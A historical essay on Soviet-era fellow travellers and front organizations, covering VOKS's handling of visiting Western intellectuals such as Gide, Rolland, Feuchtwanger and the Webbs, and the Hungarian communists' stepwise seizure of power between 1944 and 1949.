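Few members of the American League or the Youth Congress had seen the Soviet Union. They relied on other people's accounts, and those of famous writers and scholars who had visited but not joined the party were especially persuasive. Cœuré and Mazuy estimate in *Cousu de fil rouge* (2012) that tens of thousands of European intellectuals made the trip between the 1920s and the 1980s.

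These fellow travellers knew they were helping the Soviet Union, unlike the unwitting members of a front. But they did not always know how their hosts had prepared what they saw, or what was happening out of sight. Someone who praised the country in 1937 might not have known about the famine and the arrests. Others deceived themselves by dismissing reports they had good reason to believe. Some believed the reports but kept silent because they thought criticism would help Hitler. Others gave their support on conditions, and withdrew it when the Soviet Union did not meet them.

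### How VOKS received its guests

VOKS, the All-Union Society for Cultural Relations with Foreign Countries, looked after most of these visitors. The Soviet party and state set it up in 1925, but it presented itself as a society for cultural exchange. Ludmila Stern reconstructed how it worked from its internal files in *Western Intellectuals and the Soviet Union, 1920–40*. Its first head, Trotsky's sister Olga Kameneva, looked for foreigners who could become "conduits" of Soviet influence. Aleksandr Arosev, a former diplomat who ran it from 1934 to 1937, told the party's leaders that VOKS and the state travel agency dealt with an "enormous vacillating mass" of professional people whom nobody else was trying to influence. The number of visitors nearly doubled every year after 1929 and peaked in the mid-1930s.

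Important guests often travelled at Soviet expense. VOKS offered the composer Maurice Ravel his fare, his hotel and ten concerts at 1,000 roubles each, though he never came. Soviet publishers printed foreign writers in editions of hundreds of thousands and paid them royalties that they could not take out of the country, which gave them a reason to come back. In 1935 Arosev invited the French writers Luc Durtain and Charles Vildrac to be his guests for two weeks and then travel on their royalties.

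Honours probably mattered more than money to people already well off. In July 1931 Soviet officials celebrated George Bernard Shaw's 75th birthday in one of Moscow's grandest halls, and the speakers told him what they hoped he would say when he got home. Shaw replied that he had been telling people "the real truth about Russia" for ten years.

The painter Albert Marquet, who visited in 1934, had no strong political views. Before he arrived, VOKS told a Moscow museum to take his paintings out of storage and display them prominently. Young artists crowded round him and said they had always dreamed of learning from him. The welcome moved Marquet, who had not expected to find so many friends there. Back in Paris he told people that he understood little of politics but had liked a large country where money did not determine people's lives. Of all the visitors described here, he is the clearest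 case of someone who knew little about the country, and he could hardly have known that his paintings had been in storage until shortly before his visit.

### What the guides wrote down

VOKS gave visitors an interpreter, who also guided them and wrote reports on them. The usual tour included the Moscow Metro, a model school, a railway station's room for mothers and children, and Bolshevo, a commune for young offenders. In 1936 Arosev introduced a standard form with spaces for the visitor's remarks and an assessment of their character. In May 1937 he asked the guides to expand their reports and "write more fiction", by which he seems to have meant livelier and more revealing accounts of conversations.

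The tours did not always go as planned. One guide took a group to a collective farm outside Moscow and found flies, dirty children and a school that was "sheer hell inside". In 1936 Gabrielle Duchêne, a French feminist and an old friend of the Soviet Union, was visiting Bolshevo when an inmate introduced himself as the stepson of the sculptor Jacques Lipchitz. He said he had been locked up there for six years and asked her to take a message to his mother in France. Her guide recommended avoiding such meetings in future, and the report went to VOKS's secret department.

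Lipchitz had toured the Soviet Union in 1935, when he was known to be looking for his stepson. He praised Soviet art, promised to lecture about it in Paris and accepted a commission for a bust of Felix Dzerzhinsky, the founder of the Soviet secret police. Stern wonders whether he was trying to stay on good terms with the people holding the boy, who was not freed until 1957. A grateful letter in the VOKS files could therefore have been written out of fear.

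The guides were poor at predicting what their visitors would do next. In 1929 Ludmila Rastigher-Ronskaya escorted the French travel writer Andrée Viollis through Central Asia, where the trains were crowded and the hotels full. She explained both as growing pains, but reported that Viollis was fundamentally alien to everything Soviet and might write something damaging. Yet years later Viollis was still eager to go back. André Gide was full of praise throughout his visit in 1936 and then published a critical book, while Lion Feuchtwanger complained for weeks and then published a flattering one.

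Most visitors were already sympathetic when they arrived, and many asked to see the places VOKS wanted to show them, so it is hard to tell how much the hospitality changed anyone's mind. It seems to have worked on Marquet, but he was unusual in arriving with so few opinions. The British publisher Victor Gollancz wrote in July 1937 that he had never thought such hospitality possible, and his Left Book Club sent more parties of tourists. Soviet officials also gave him a long list of books to publish, but only one of them appeared in the club's 1937 catalogue.

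### Taking over a friendly society in London

VOKS also tried to direct societies of sympathizers abroad. The members of Britain's Society for Cultural Relations included Beatrice Webb, Bertrand Russell and E. M. Forster, but its honorary secretary, Catherine Rabinovich, would not use it for politics. In 1930 VOKS's representatives in London decided to remove her. They added Soviet members to the executive committee and kept the society's finance commission, with a Soviet trade official as its real leader. The British members accepted Rabinovich's resignation on grounds of ill health, and the treasurer left with her.

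Moscow then asked the society to support the trial of the so-called Industrial Party, a group of Soviet engineers accused of sabotage. Sergey Ingulov, who had carried out the takeover, replied that even putting the subject on the agenda would cause a scandal. VOKS had taken control of the society's office, as communists did in front organizations, but the society's prominent members would not endorse everything Moscow asked them to. The society grew from 600 members in 1931 to about 1,500 in 1935, and it continued to show films and arrange lectures.

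### The Paris congress of 1935

In June 1935 writers from many countries met in Paris for the International Congress for the Defence of Culture. Twenty-four French writers, including several well-known communists, had signed the invitation, but its wording was vague enough to appeal to any opponent of fascism. Gide, who was 65 and one of the most admired novelists in France, gave the opening address. He had declared his sympathy for communism a few years earlier. The poet Boris Pasternak and the short-story writer Isaac Babel arrived late, and Stern thinks the Soviet authorities would not have let them come without pressure from French writers.

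Some delegates raised the case of Victor Serge, a French-speaking revolutionary whom the Soviet authorities had deported to Orenburg. Soviet delegates defended his treatment. Gide took the matter up with the Soviet ambassador after the congress. He therefore knew a year before his own journey that the Soviet state was persecuting a writer, but he still supported the Soviet Union in public.

### André Gide

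Serge was allowed to leave the Soviet Union in April 1936 and published an open letter urging Gide to keep his eyes open there. Gide arrived in June. His hosts knew he disliked arranged programmes, so they planned one that would look spontaneous, with meetings where students would show him how popular he was. He travelled with several friends and spent time with Pasternak and the novelist Boris Pilnyak, whom Arosev later blamed for influencing him badly.

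In *Return from the USSR*, published that November, Gide still praised the warmth of the people he had met. But he doubted whether thought was less free in any other country, even Hitler's Germany. He wrote that when he tried to send Stalin a telegram of thanks from Georgia, he was told he could not address Stalin simply as "you" and had to add a phrase such as "leader of the workers". He also wrote that his guide had an answer for everything, but that the information was never precise "except when it is wrong".

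The first Moscow trial ended in August 1936, just as Gide was leaving the Soviet Union. Serge, who talked with him in Paris and again in Brussels in January 1937, noted that Gide had no illusions about the trial. He remembered him as "full of scruples and doubts", feeling that he had to cross a frontier but hardly daring to. Serge's account fits conditional support better than sudden disillusionment. Gide had backed the Soviet Union because he expected it to free people, and when he found that it did not, he said so. He described the country more honestly than Feuchtwanger did, although the historian Walter Laqueur considers Gide, perhaps rightly, the more politically naive of the two.

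### Romain Rolland

Romain Rolland, a Nobel laureate famous for opposing the First World War, missed the Paris congress because he was in Moscow. Arosev had met him in Poland and lodged him in his own Kremlin apartment. On 28 June 1935 Rolland met Stalin and asked him about Serge and about a new law that extended adult punishments, including death, to children from the age of twelve. According to the introduction to Neodemocracy's *Interview of Stalin with Romain Rolland* (2020), a translation on a partisan website, Stalin told him that many people had entered the country illegally to murder Soviet leaders, and that most of those captured had been shot.

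He kept a diary of the visit and sealed it for fifty years. In it he admired much of what he saw but noted that the leaders and their favourites lived in privilege while ordinary people struggled for bread and housing. In public he defended the Soviet Union and attacked Gide's book in *Pravda*, the Soviet party's newspaper. In 1937 he wrote privately to Stalin to plead for Bukharin, the former Comintern leader, but received no reply.

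Serge learned in 1938 that Rolland was recording his doubts in a diary and had left it with friends because he was afraid to keep it himself. Serge concluded that Rolland's conscience was "not dead but dimmed". Serge's information was second-hand, and he had reason to resent Rolland's silence, though Rolland's appeal to Stalin had probably helped to free him. But the sealed diary and the letter about Bukharin support Serge's account.

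By 1937 at the latest, Rolland's silence was therefore deliberate. His strongest motive was probably that he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to Hitler, but he also had personal ties. In 1934 he had married Maria Kudasheva, a Soviet citizen with a son in Moscow, and VOKS had helped with her travel permit and her apartment. Stern thinks such favours gradually made him dependent on his Soviet contacts. He did not publicly condemn the Soviet Union even after its pact with Hitler, although he wrote to the French prime minister in support of the war against Germany.

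### Lion Feuchtwanger

The German Jewish novelist Lion Feuchtwanger had lost his home to the Nazis and was living in France. The journalist Mikhail Koltsov invited him to Moscow, hoping he would answer Gide, and Feuchtwanger arrived in December 1936. His interpreter, D. Karavkina, reported on him almost daily. In *Moscow 1937*, Stern (2007) compared her reports with the book Feuchtwanger published a few months later.

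Feuchtwanger trusted Karavkina and told her what he thought. He calculated that resort staff earned 70 roubles a month, while a pair of shoes cost 180. An actress told him she had slept in a park for two weeks because she had nowhere to live. The widow of Erich Mühsam, a German anarchist whom the Nazis had murdered, burst into Feuchtwanger's room and told him the Soviet police had arrested her. He was annoyed at being drawn into her troubles but agreed to see her again. Georgi Dimitrov spent an hour and a half explaining the August trial to him but failed to convince him.

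Feuchtwanger wrote an article about Gide for *Pravda*, and the editor wanted him to change what he had said about the cult of Stalin. Feuchtwanger said this proved Gide right, but then made all the changes except one, refusing to give up a sentence about tolerance.

On 8 January 1937 Lion Feuchtwanger talked with Stalin for three hours. Later that month he attended the second Moscow trial, at which Karl Radek and other old Bolsheviks confessed to treason. In his book *Moscow 1937*, he wrote that in the courtroom "I felt my doubts dissolve like salt in water". He found everyone in Moscow contented. He also stated that Soviet newspapers had not censored his articles, perhaps telling himself that this was true because he had made the changes to them himself.

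Stern thinks the meeting with Stalin most likely changed his mind. That is plausible, but Karavkina's reports stop four days before the meeting, so nobody recorded what he said in private afterwards. He had already told her that the first trial had lost the Soviet Union two thirds of its supporters abroad and that someone needed to explain it better. He may have wanted to be persuaded so that he could explain it himself. Greed is a less likely motive. Karavkina, who was hardly generous to him, noted that he had been easy to deal with over a film contract and preferred a Soviet production to a better-paid American one.

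Feuchtwanger seems to have sincerely come to believe the confessions, which would be self-deception, given how well he had understood the objections a month earlier. But his book also kept silent about Mühsam's widow, the homeless actress and the price of shoes, and he cannot have forgotten all of them. According to Laqueur, he lost interest in Moscow and the trials once he had left.

### Sidney and Beatrice Webb

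The Webbs, the leading researchers of British socialism and co-founders of the London School of Economics, were both over seventy when they toured the Soviet Union in 1932. VOKS recorded that they came home enthusiastic, planned a broadcast, articles and a book, and wanted more Soviet materials quickly. The book, *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, came out in 1935 and ran to more than a thousand pages. They dropped the question mark from the 1937 edition.

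The Webbs had heard about the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions. Malcolm Muggeridge, who was married to Beatrice's niece, described it in the *Manchester Guardian* in March 1933. The Webbs discussed the reports in their book and rejected them, arguing that there had been local crop failures and that peasants who refused to work were partly to blame. They relied heavily on official documents that described how Soviet institutions were supposed to work. They had used such documents successfully when studying British trade unions and local government, where a researcher could check them against a free press and open opposition.

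The Webbs are best described as having deceived themselves. They listened to the contrary evidence but trusted the Soviet government's account over that of a relative who had been there. Nothing suggests that they secretly believed in the famine.

| Person | What they knew, and when | What they said in public | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marquet | Little about Soviet politics in 1934 | Had liked the country | Ignorance |
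| The Webbs | Reports of famine from 1933 | Denied a general famine in 1935 | Self-deception |
| Rolland | Executions by June 1935; Bukharin's danger in 1937 | Defended the Soviet Union | Knowing silence |
| Feuchtwanger | Censorship, poverty and an arrest by January 1937 | Praised the country and the second trial | Self-deception about the trial, silence about the rest |
| Gide | Serge's case in 1935; conditions in the country in 1936 | Support, then criticism from November 1936 | Conditional support |

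### Why they sympathized

The American sociologist Paul Hollander argued in *Political Pilgrims* (1981) that intellectuals who felt estranged from their own societies went looking for a better one. This made them easy to impress, and their hosts flattered them and controlled what they saw. The Depression and the rise of fascism gave people reasons to despair of the West. But alienation doesn't explain why Gide and Feuchtwanger wrote such different books, since both were unhappy with Western society and both heard about Soviet repression. The argument also fits Sidney Webb rather badly, since he had sat in the British cabinet until 1931, although that government's collapse shook his faith in gradual reform.

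The British historian David Caute put more emphasis on fellow travellers' beliefs. In *The Fellow-Travellers* (1973) he described them as heirs of the Enlightenment who trusted in reason, science and planning and thought they saw all three at work in the Soviet Union. This explains the Webbs very well. Caute also noticed that fellow travellers preferred revolution abroad and did not necessarily want one at home. Feuchtwanger told Karavkina that however wonderful the Soviet Union was, he still preferred to live in Europe. A belief in progress, however, could also lead someone to condemn Stalin, as it did Gide, so it explains why people were attracted to the Soviet Union better than why they stayed loyal.

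Michael David-Fox argues in *Showcasing the Great Experiment* that the visits changed the Soviet system as well as the visitors, because officials who taught foreigners to see the future taking shape in a building site were also learning to see their own country that way. Rastigher-Ronskaya encouraged this view when she told Viollis to compare Bukhara's hotels with the mud huts of the year before. Visitors also used the relationship for their own purposes. Feuchtwanger spent much of his time in Moscow negotiating with publishers, and Rolland complained to VOKS when his press cuttings did not arrive.

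Mutual use explains the archival details better than simple seduction does. Stern writes of seduction and manipulation, but her evidence also includes visitors who asked for favours, argued with their guides and ignored instructions. Still, the hosts knew more than their visitors. Feuchtwanger knew what he was getting from his Soviet publishers, but he did not know that Karavkina was recording the names of Soviet writers who had spoken too freely to him. David-Fox's account also needs to be combined with the other two explanations. Hollander and Caute help to explain why the Soviet Union appealed to these people in the first place, and fear of Hitler explains much of the silence after 1933.

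### What sympathizers could give and take away

In 1930 VOKS's London representative wrote that VOKS could influence "circles otherwise inaccessible for indoctrination". Everyone expected party members to praise the Five-Year Plan, but when Gide or the Webbs praised it, readers could assume that they had looked at the evidence and made up their own minds. Henri Barbusse, himself a party member, argued that his weekly *Monde* was valuable because it reached people who would never trust a communist newspaper.

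Sympathizers also knew their colleagues and could advise Soviet officials on how to approach them. In 1935 the novelist André Malraux sent the writer Pierre Drieu La Rochelle to VOKS, described him as an honest opponent and suggested giving him an experienced interpreter and showing him an impressive construction site. This did not win Drieu over, and in 1936 he joined the fascist party that the former communist Jacques Doriot had just founded.

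The independence that made fellow travellers convincing also meant the party could not discipline them. When Gide decided to publish his criticism of the Soviet Union, several writers tried to dissuade him, partly because the Spanish Civil War had begun and the Soviet Union was helping the Republic. For the same reason, Malraux refused to discredit the Soviet Union. Afterwards the sociologist Georges Friedmann, who had himself objected to the sentences in the August trial, attacked Gide's book in the review *Europe* and reported to Moscow that the article had made a strong impression on Gide.

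The communist press now treated Gide as an enemy, and Soviet publishers stopped printing him. Delegates denounced him at the next international writers' congress, held in Spain in 1937. He answered his critics that summer with a harsher second book with more facts and figures. He lost friends and a large Soviet readership over the break, but his reputation outside the communist movement survived, and he won the Nobel Prize in 1947.

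Gide's Soviet hosts had much more to lose. After his book appeared, Arosev wrote to the party leadership that Koltsov had been wrong to invite Gide and that Pasternak and Pilnyak had been a bad influence on him. Pasternak survived, but Stalin's police arrested Arosev in 1937 and later Pilnyak and Koltsov, and all three were shot.

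## Hungary, 1944–1949: from coalition to one-party rule

In Hungary a broad anti-fascist coalition ended in communist rule. Hungary had fought on Germany's side, and the Soviet army occupied it between the autumn of 1944 and April 1945. The Hungarian Communist Party emerged from twenty-five years underground with a few thousand members, and by May 1949 it had no legal opponents left. Its leader, Mátyás Rákosi, had been a people's commissar in the short-lived Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 and had spent fifteen years in prison under Admiral Horthy's right-wing regime. On 29 February 1952 he explained to students at the party's college how the communists had won. The lecture, published as *Népi demokráciánk útja* (1952) ("The Road of Our People's Democracy"), describes the party's tactics frankly but is evasive about the Soviet army.

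### The Independence Front

In December 1944 the communists joined Social Democrats, Smallholders, the National Peasant Party and a small middle-class party in the Hungarian National Independence Front. The Front wanted Hungary to fight Germany, break up the great estates and introduce democratic rights, and it left most business in private hands. The Smallholders were by far the largest party. They had begun as a peasant party but soon attracted the urban middle class, the churches and supporters of the old regime, who had no other party to support.

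A Provisional National Assembly, chosen at public meetings in towns that the Red Army held, met on 21 December. According to Rubicon's *Was there a possibility of a democratic Hungary in 1945*, communists and Social Democrats made up almost 58% of its members. It hardly mattered as a parliament, since it sat for only 28 hours in all.

Many communists disliked the coalition. They saw the Red Army's arrival as their chance to restore the dictatorship of 1919, and told their leaders, "This is not what we expected of you." Rákosi recalled that the leaders had discussed that aim only in narrow party circles, because even a theoretical debate about it would have alarmed their partners. As in Saxony in 1923, the partners did not know what the communists wanted the coalition for.

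The party's early demands were therefore modest. The land reform of March 1945 spared peasant farms of up to 200 holds (about 115 hectares), so most of the richer peasants had no reason to resist it. The communists first asked for state supervision of the banks and only later for state ownership. They nationalized industry in four or five stages over several years.

### Three elections

| | November 1945 | August 1947 | May 1949 |
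|---|---|---|---|
| Smallholders | 57.0%, 245 seats | 15.3%, 68 seats | On the single list |
| Communists | 17.0%, 70 seats | 22.3%, 100 seats | On the single list |
| Social Democrats | 17.4%, 69 seats | 14.9%, 67 seats | Merged with the communists in 1948 |
| National Peasant Party | 6.9%, 23 seats | 8.3%, 36 seats | On the single list |
| Other parties | 1.7%, 2 seats | 39.3%, 140 seats | None allowed to stand |
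| Single list | | | About 97%, all 402 seats |

The election of 1945 was largely free. The communists made large gains in 1947, but the combined vote of the left (Communists, Social Democrats and the National Peasant Party) rose only from 41.2% to 45.4%. Most of the voters who had opposed the left in 1945 still opposed it in 1947, but they were now split among half a dozen parties. Even the left's small gain is suspect, because the authorities had struck many opponents off the electoral roll, and communist activists voted repeatedly with the blue slips meant for people away from home.

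Rákosi blamed the disorder on polling day on Social Democratic provocations and on his interior minister, László Rajk, whom the regime had hanged as a traitor in 1949.

### The interior ministry and the police

In 1945 the Smallholders had 60% of the seats and could in theory have governed alone. The communists' discipline might have let them prevail in a meeting of undecided people, but it could not overcome a rival party with a majority.

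The Soviet Union secured a coalition government in Hungary before the election. It first wanted all the parties to stand on a joint list, but Western governments and every Hungarian party except the communists objected. As a compromise, the parties announced before the vote that they would form a coalition whatever the result (Baják and Ihász 2008, *The Hungarian National Museum History Exhibition Guide 4*). The Allied Control Commission, which supervised the defeated country, had American and British members, but according to Country Studies, its Soviet chairman, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, had absolute control.

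After the election the Smallholders took the premiership and half the ministries. The communists demanded the interior ministry, which ran the police, and got it after some delay. They also set up a Supreme Economic Council, through which they gradually gained influence over the most important economic posts.

The communists treated the political police differently from every other institution. Rákosi said that his party had claimed the leadership of State Security from the first minute and refused to share its posts among the coalition parties. The communists kept the army weak because they could not yet be sure of controlling it and did not want anyone else to. The armistice allowed Hungary 65,000 to 70,000 soldiers, but until 1948 it had only 12,000, most of them in small border posts. Budapest had no garrison, and the government sometimes struggled to find a guard of honour for a new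 ambassador.

### Allies inside other parties

The communists expected their opponents to gather in the Smallholders' Party, so from 1944 they supported the National Peasant Party as a rival for the votes of poor peasants. Rákosi called the Peasant Party a faithful ally. It was publicly separate from the Communist Party, so a villager could vote for it as an alternative to the communists without knowing how closely its leaders worked with them.

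Some Social Democrats secretly supported the communists. Sándor Rónai, one of the Social Democratic Party's leaders, wanted to join the communists in 1945, but they persuaded him that he could help them more by staying where he was. Unlike the members of a 1920s fraction, he had no communist membership card for his colleagues to discover, and he could argue for cooperation as a fellow Social Democrat.

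Nobody knows how many Social Democrats were secretly communists. Others, including the party leaders Árpád Szakasits and György Marosán, openly favoured a close alliance with the communists, and some of them sincerely believed that workers should have one party. To an ordinary member, a secret communist and a left-wing Social Democrat would have sounded much the same. In many places the communists also had liaison committees with the other parties, which let them reach those parties' members without going through the leaders.

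### Salami tactics

On 5 March 1946 the communists, Social Democrats, National Peasant Party and trade unions formed a Left Bloc. It demanded that the Smallholders expel their most "reactionary" deputies and brought workers onto the streets of Budapest to support the demand. The Smallholders gave way and expelled 21 deputies, by Rákosi's count. They also agreed that the state would take over several large industrial works and that trade unionists would sit on the committees purging the civil service.

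The Smallholders kept their majority after the first expulsion, with about 224 of the 409 elected seats. But they had shown that, despite winning 57% of the vote, they would punish their own members when the losing parties demanded it. Losing another twenty deputies would take them below half, and more expulsions followed, some of single members and some of small groups.

This is what Rákosi meant by salami tactics, though he did not claim to have invented the phrase. The usual evidence that he coined it is the 1952 lecture, given almost three years after the communists took full control, but reference works often date the coinage to the late 1940s. In the Hungarian text he says that people "then" called this piecemeal work salami tactics, without saying who. The translation quoted in *Salami and Reparations* keeps this sense with "In those days this was called". The abridged English version,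 *How we took over Hungary* (Rakosi, 1952), changes it to "we called". It also gives the size of the Budapest demonstration as more than 40,000 people instead of more than 400,000. The historian Norman Stone suggested that the phrase may have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, a Smallholder who became one of the communists' fiercest opponents.

TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics* brought the phrase to American readers that April, explaining it as demanding a little more each day and using the banks and mines as examples. In the lecture, these examples come much earlier, and the phrase refers to the expulsions from the Smallholders' Party. Both methods were gradual, but only the expulsions required the party to remove its own members.

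The Smallholder leaders put up with this because they expected the Soviet troops to leave once Hungary had a peace treaty, and hoped to keep the coalition going until then. The Allies signed the treaty in Paris on 10 February 1947. It was to restore Hungary's sovereignty that September, but it also allowed the Soviet Union to keep troops in Hungary to maintain its connection with its occupation zone in Austria, so the withdrawal the Smallholders were waiting for did not happen.

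### The arrest of Béla Kovács

In the winter of 1946–47 the political police announced that they had uncovered a conspiracy to restore the old regime. They used prisoners' confessions to implicate more and more Smallholders, and eventually accused the party's general secretary, Béla Kovács. Parliament refused to lift his immunity, and at the end of February 1947 Soviet soldiers arrested him.

Papers Past's *Sharp Note To Russia* reported that the United States called the charges unwarranted and accused the Soviet Union of unjustified interference. Sviridov (1947), in *The Acting Chairman of the Allied Control Commission for Hungary (Sviridov)*, answered that the threat to Hungarian democracy had come from the conspirators, not the minority parties. His answer implied that the party that had won the election was plotting to overthrow the government it led.

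A British minister told parliament that all the coalition parties, including the Smallholders, had agreed on 11 March that the conspiracy "should be liquidated as soon as possible" (Hansard, 1947). After the arrest, Smallholders who objected could expect to become suspects themselves.

Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy asked the Soviet authorities to hand Kovács over. On 28 May, while Nagy was on holiday in Switzerland, Rákosi chaired a special cabinet meeting to discuss their reply. The Soviets had refused because their investigation was unfinished, according to the government statement that the American envoy forwarded to Washington (Schoenfeld, 1947). The communists now accused Nagy of leading the conspiracy. He resigned on 31 May and never returned to Hungary. Two weeks later Sviridov called the idea that a minority had taken control of Hungary an "unfounded fiction".

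In his lecture, Rákosi said that the conspiracy's threads led to Kovács but did not say who arrested him. He claimed that the Soviet Union had never intervened in Hungary by force and that the enemy could not name a single example. The "interventions" he acknowledged were favours, such as cancelling half of Hungary's reparations and sending prisoners of war home early. He was more candid in a passage quoted in Rubicon's *Strike a blow*, where he wrote that the Smallholders' Party had shown no major cracks from outside until Kovács's arrest. If so, the arrest damaged the party more than a year of salami tactics had.

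### The merger and the single list

The communists called an election for August 1947, while the groups breaking away from the Smallholders were still organizing. The Left Bloc won 203 of the 411 seats, three short of the absolute majority that Rákosi told his students it had. That autumn the authorities annulled the 49 seats won by Pfeiffer's new party, which gave the Bloc a comfortable majority of the remaining 362.

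The communists next set up a special committee to deal with the Social Democrats, accused the party's independent leaders of working with fascists and foreign spies, and encouraged its members to change parties. Rákosi claimed that 40,000 people applied to join the Communist Party in a single week of February 1948, and more than 200,000 in the first three months of the year, about half of them Social Democratic workers. He took this as proof that the communists had won the workers' support. Some applicants had surely changed their minds, but others probably applied because it was clear by then that the communists would control jobs and promotions.

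On 18 February the left-wing Social Democrats expelled their opponents and proposed a merger with the communists. The communists consulted Moscow on every important question and set up committees to decide which Social Democrats could join. That June the two parties became the Hungarian Working People's Party. Szakasits was its chairman, a post with little power, and Rákosi ran the party. In 1950 the regime imprisoned Szakasits and Marosán, while Rónai became head of state.

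In February 1949 a new People's Front replaced the Independence Front. The remaining parties joined it, including the Smallholders and the National Peasant Party, which by then existed only in name. In the May election, voters could only accept or reject the Front's list.

### What each method contributed

The communists won a real following by persuasion. Land reform had given land to more than half a million people, and when former owners began suing to recover it in early 1946, the communists promised to defend the new farms. That August they also helped to end the worst inflation on record by introducing a new currency. According to a Hungarian biography on MEK, the national library's electronic library, opinion polls in 1947 found Rákosi the most respected politician in the country. But his party won only 22% of the vote in an election held while communists ran the interior ministry,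 and that is probably close to the most support it gained by persuasion.

Party membership is a poor measure of support. Communist Crimes, an online history of communist regimes, says the Communist Party had more than 600,000 members by January 1946, two months after it received only about 800,000 votes. Hardly any party in a free country has three members for every four voters. Many people must have joined for protection or a job.

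Secret and close allies helped the Communists most at the end. These allies could not have broken the Smallholders without the police, but they made the 1948 merger with the Communists look like the Social Democrats' own decision. They also made resistance harder to organize, because an independent Social Democrat could not be sure which colleagues to trust.

The police did much more, producing the accusations that justified each expulsion and making it dangerous to defend the accused. The communists owed their control of the police to the Soviet Union, since a majority party free to choose its partners would hardly have given the interior ministry to a party with 17% of the vote. When the police reached the limit of their legal powers, as they did with Kovács, Soviet soldiers took over. The French Radicals had been able to leave the Popular Front and form another government, but the Smallholders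 could not, even though they had more seats than the Radicals ever had.

### France and Italy

Communists in France and Italy also entered coalition governments in 1944. They too had fought the Germans and had at least as much support as Hungary's communists. In 1946 the French communists won about 28% of the vote and became the largest party, while the Italian communists won about 19%. Italy's communists also had a close ally in Pietro Nenni, whose Socialist Party won more votes than they did.

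In May 1947 the French and Italian communist parties lost their places in government. The French prime minister, Paul Ramadier, dismissed his communist ministers after they voted against his wage policy. In Italy, Alcide De Gasperi resigned and formed a new government without the communists or Nenni's socialists. The communists responded with protests and strikes but did not regain office. At the end of that month, Hungary's prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, lost his post, although he led the largest party in the governing coalition and the communists had joined it as a minority.

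Popular support and friends in other parties were therefore not enough to keep communists in office, let alone give them sole power. Comparing Hungary with France and Italy cannot separate the effect of Soviet troops from that of controlling the police, because the French and Italian communists had neither. De Gaulle had refused to give communists the interior ministry, and in Italy the Christian Democrats held it. American influence also worked against the communists, and Western troops were still in Italy.

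Soviet troops left Czechoslovakia at the end of 1945, but the communists there won 38% of the vote the next year, held the interior ministry and took power in February 1948. So an occupying army was not always necessary if the party had a very large following and controlled the police, though Soviet troops were still close by. The Hungarian communists, with 17% of the vote, depended much more heavily on the occupation.

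### Whether Stalin planned it

Mark (2001), in *Revolution by Degrees*, argues that Stalin intended communist rule in Eastern Europe from early in the war. Mark used party archives and wartime messages the British had intercepted from Moscow to the communist parties. These sources show that the Comintern's work continued after its official dissolution in 1943. In his account, communists were to lead broad coalitions that looked like ordinary democratic governments, divide their opponents and gain power slowly enough to avoid a quarrel with Britain and America. In countries beyond the Red Army's reach, they were to become respectable governing parties and wait for an opportunity.

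Other historians see much more improvisation. Mazower (1998), in an extract titled *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen*, describes a series of similar events that looked like a pattern only in retrospect. Rákosi had good reason to claim there was a pattern, since a lecture about a successful plan flattered both him and Stalin.

The 1945 election is the main difficulty for the view that Stalin had a fixed plan, because he let Hungarians vote freely and the Communists lost badly. Mark thinks Stalin expected the coalitions to be popular enough to win free elections, which would mean he miscalculated in Hungary. But according to Country Studies, Stalin had also told Rákosi that a takeover would have to wait ten to fifteen years, and it took about four. The aim of a takeover and the planned delay both fit Mark's argument, but the speed suggests that something changed.

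Worsening relations with the West explain only part of the change. The Left Bloc began its campaign on the day that Churchill gave his "iron curtain" speech in Missouri, so the campaign can't have been a response to the speech. Soviet soldiers arrested Kovács about two weeks before President Truman asked Congress for money to resist communism in Greece and Turkey. The peace treaty better explains the timing of the arrest, because the communists had to break the Smallholders before Hungary regained its sovereignty.

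The break with the West matters more for what happened after the summer of 1947. That September, at a meeting in Poland of European communist parties, Soviet leaders said the world had divided into two hostile camps. Late that year, while in the Soviet Union for medical treatment, Rákosi drafted notes for a talk with Stalin (published in Szabó 2000, *Rákosi Mátyás Magyarországról 1947 végén*). The merger with the Social Democrats followed within months.

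Stalin probably wanted the communists to dominate Hungary from the beginning, but had not decided how soon they should govern alone. While the French and Italian communists were in government, an open dictatorship in Budapest could have driven away their allies. Both parties were out of government by the end of May 1947, which removed this reason for waiting.

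## What members knew and how a front could be recognized

Members of a front could usually leave whenever they liked, but many did not know that communists controlled it. The Hungarian Smallholders knew who the communists in their coalition were but could not break away from them. At most four of the seven cases in the table were fronts, because the French and Hungarian coalitions were open alliances and VOKS was a Soviet agency that received visitors.

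| Case | Founder | Money | Secretary's post | What organizers told members | What a careful outsider could learn | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' International Relief, 1921–35 | Münzenberg, on a commission from Moscow | Donations and Comintern subsidies | Münzenberg | It was workers' aid and above parties | That communists ran it, and some of its political purpose | A Nazi ban in 1933; the Comintern closed the rest in 1935 |
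| League Against Imperialism, 1927–37 | Münzenberg and the Comintern | WIR and the Comintern | Communists, while it was in Berlin | It was independent of Moscow | By October 1927, its link with the Comintern | It lost its main allies by 1931 and dissolved in 1937 |
| Relief committee for the victims of German fascism, from 1933 | Münzenberg | Fundraising, with little from the Comintern | Otto Katz in Paris; Isobel Brown and Dorothy Woodman in London | It helped refugees and exposed Nazi crimes | That communists worked in its offices, but not that some evidence was false | Münzenberg gave up control in 1937, and many sponsors followed him |
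| French Popular Front, 1935–38 | Communist, socialist and Radical leaders | Separate parties with their own funds | No single secretary | It was a joint defence against fascism | Moscow's hold on the communists, but not its messages to them | The Radicals left |
| American League, 1933–40 | Communists and their sympathizers | Dues and lecture tours, with about 15% from the party | Donald Henderson, a communist | It opposed war and fascism, and no party had a majority | The party's part in founding it | It lost members after the 1939 pact and disbanded |
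| VOKS and its visitors, from 1925 | The Soviet party and state | The Soviet state | Soviet officials | It promoted cultural exchange | Poverty, censorship and some arrests | Visits continued, but the police arrested its head in 1937 |
| Hungarian Independence Front, 1944–49 | Five parties, under Soviet occupation | Separate parties with their own funds | No single secretary; communists held the interior ministry | It was a democratic coalition | Who ran the police, but not the secret allies in other parties | The communists replaced it with a single list |

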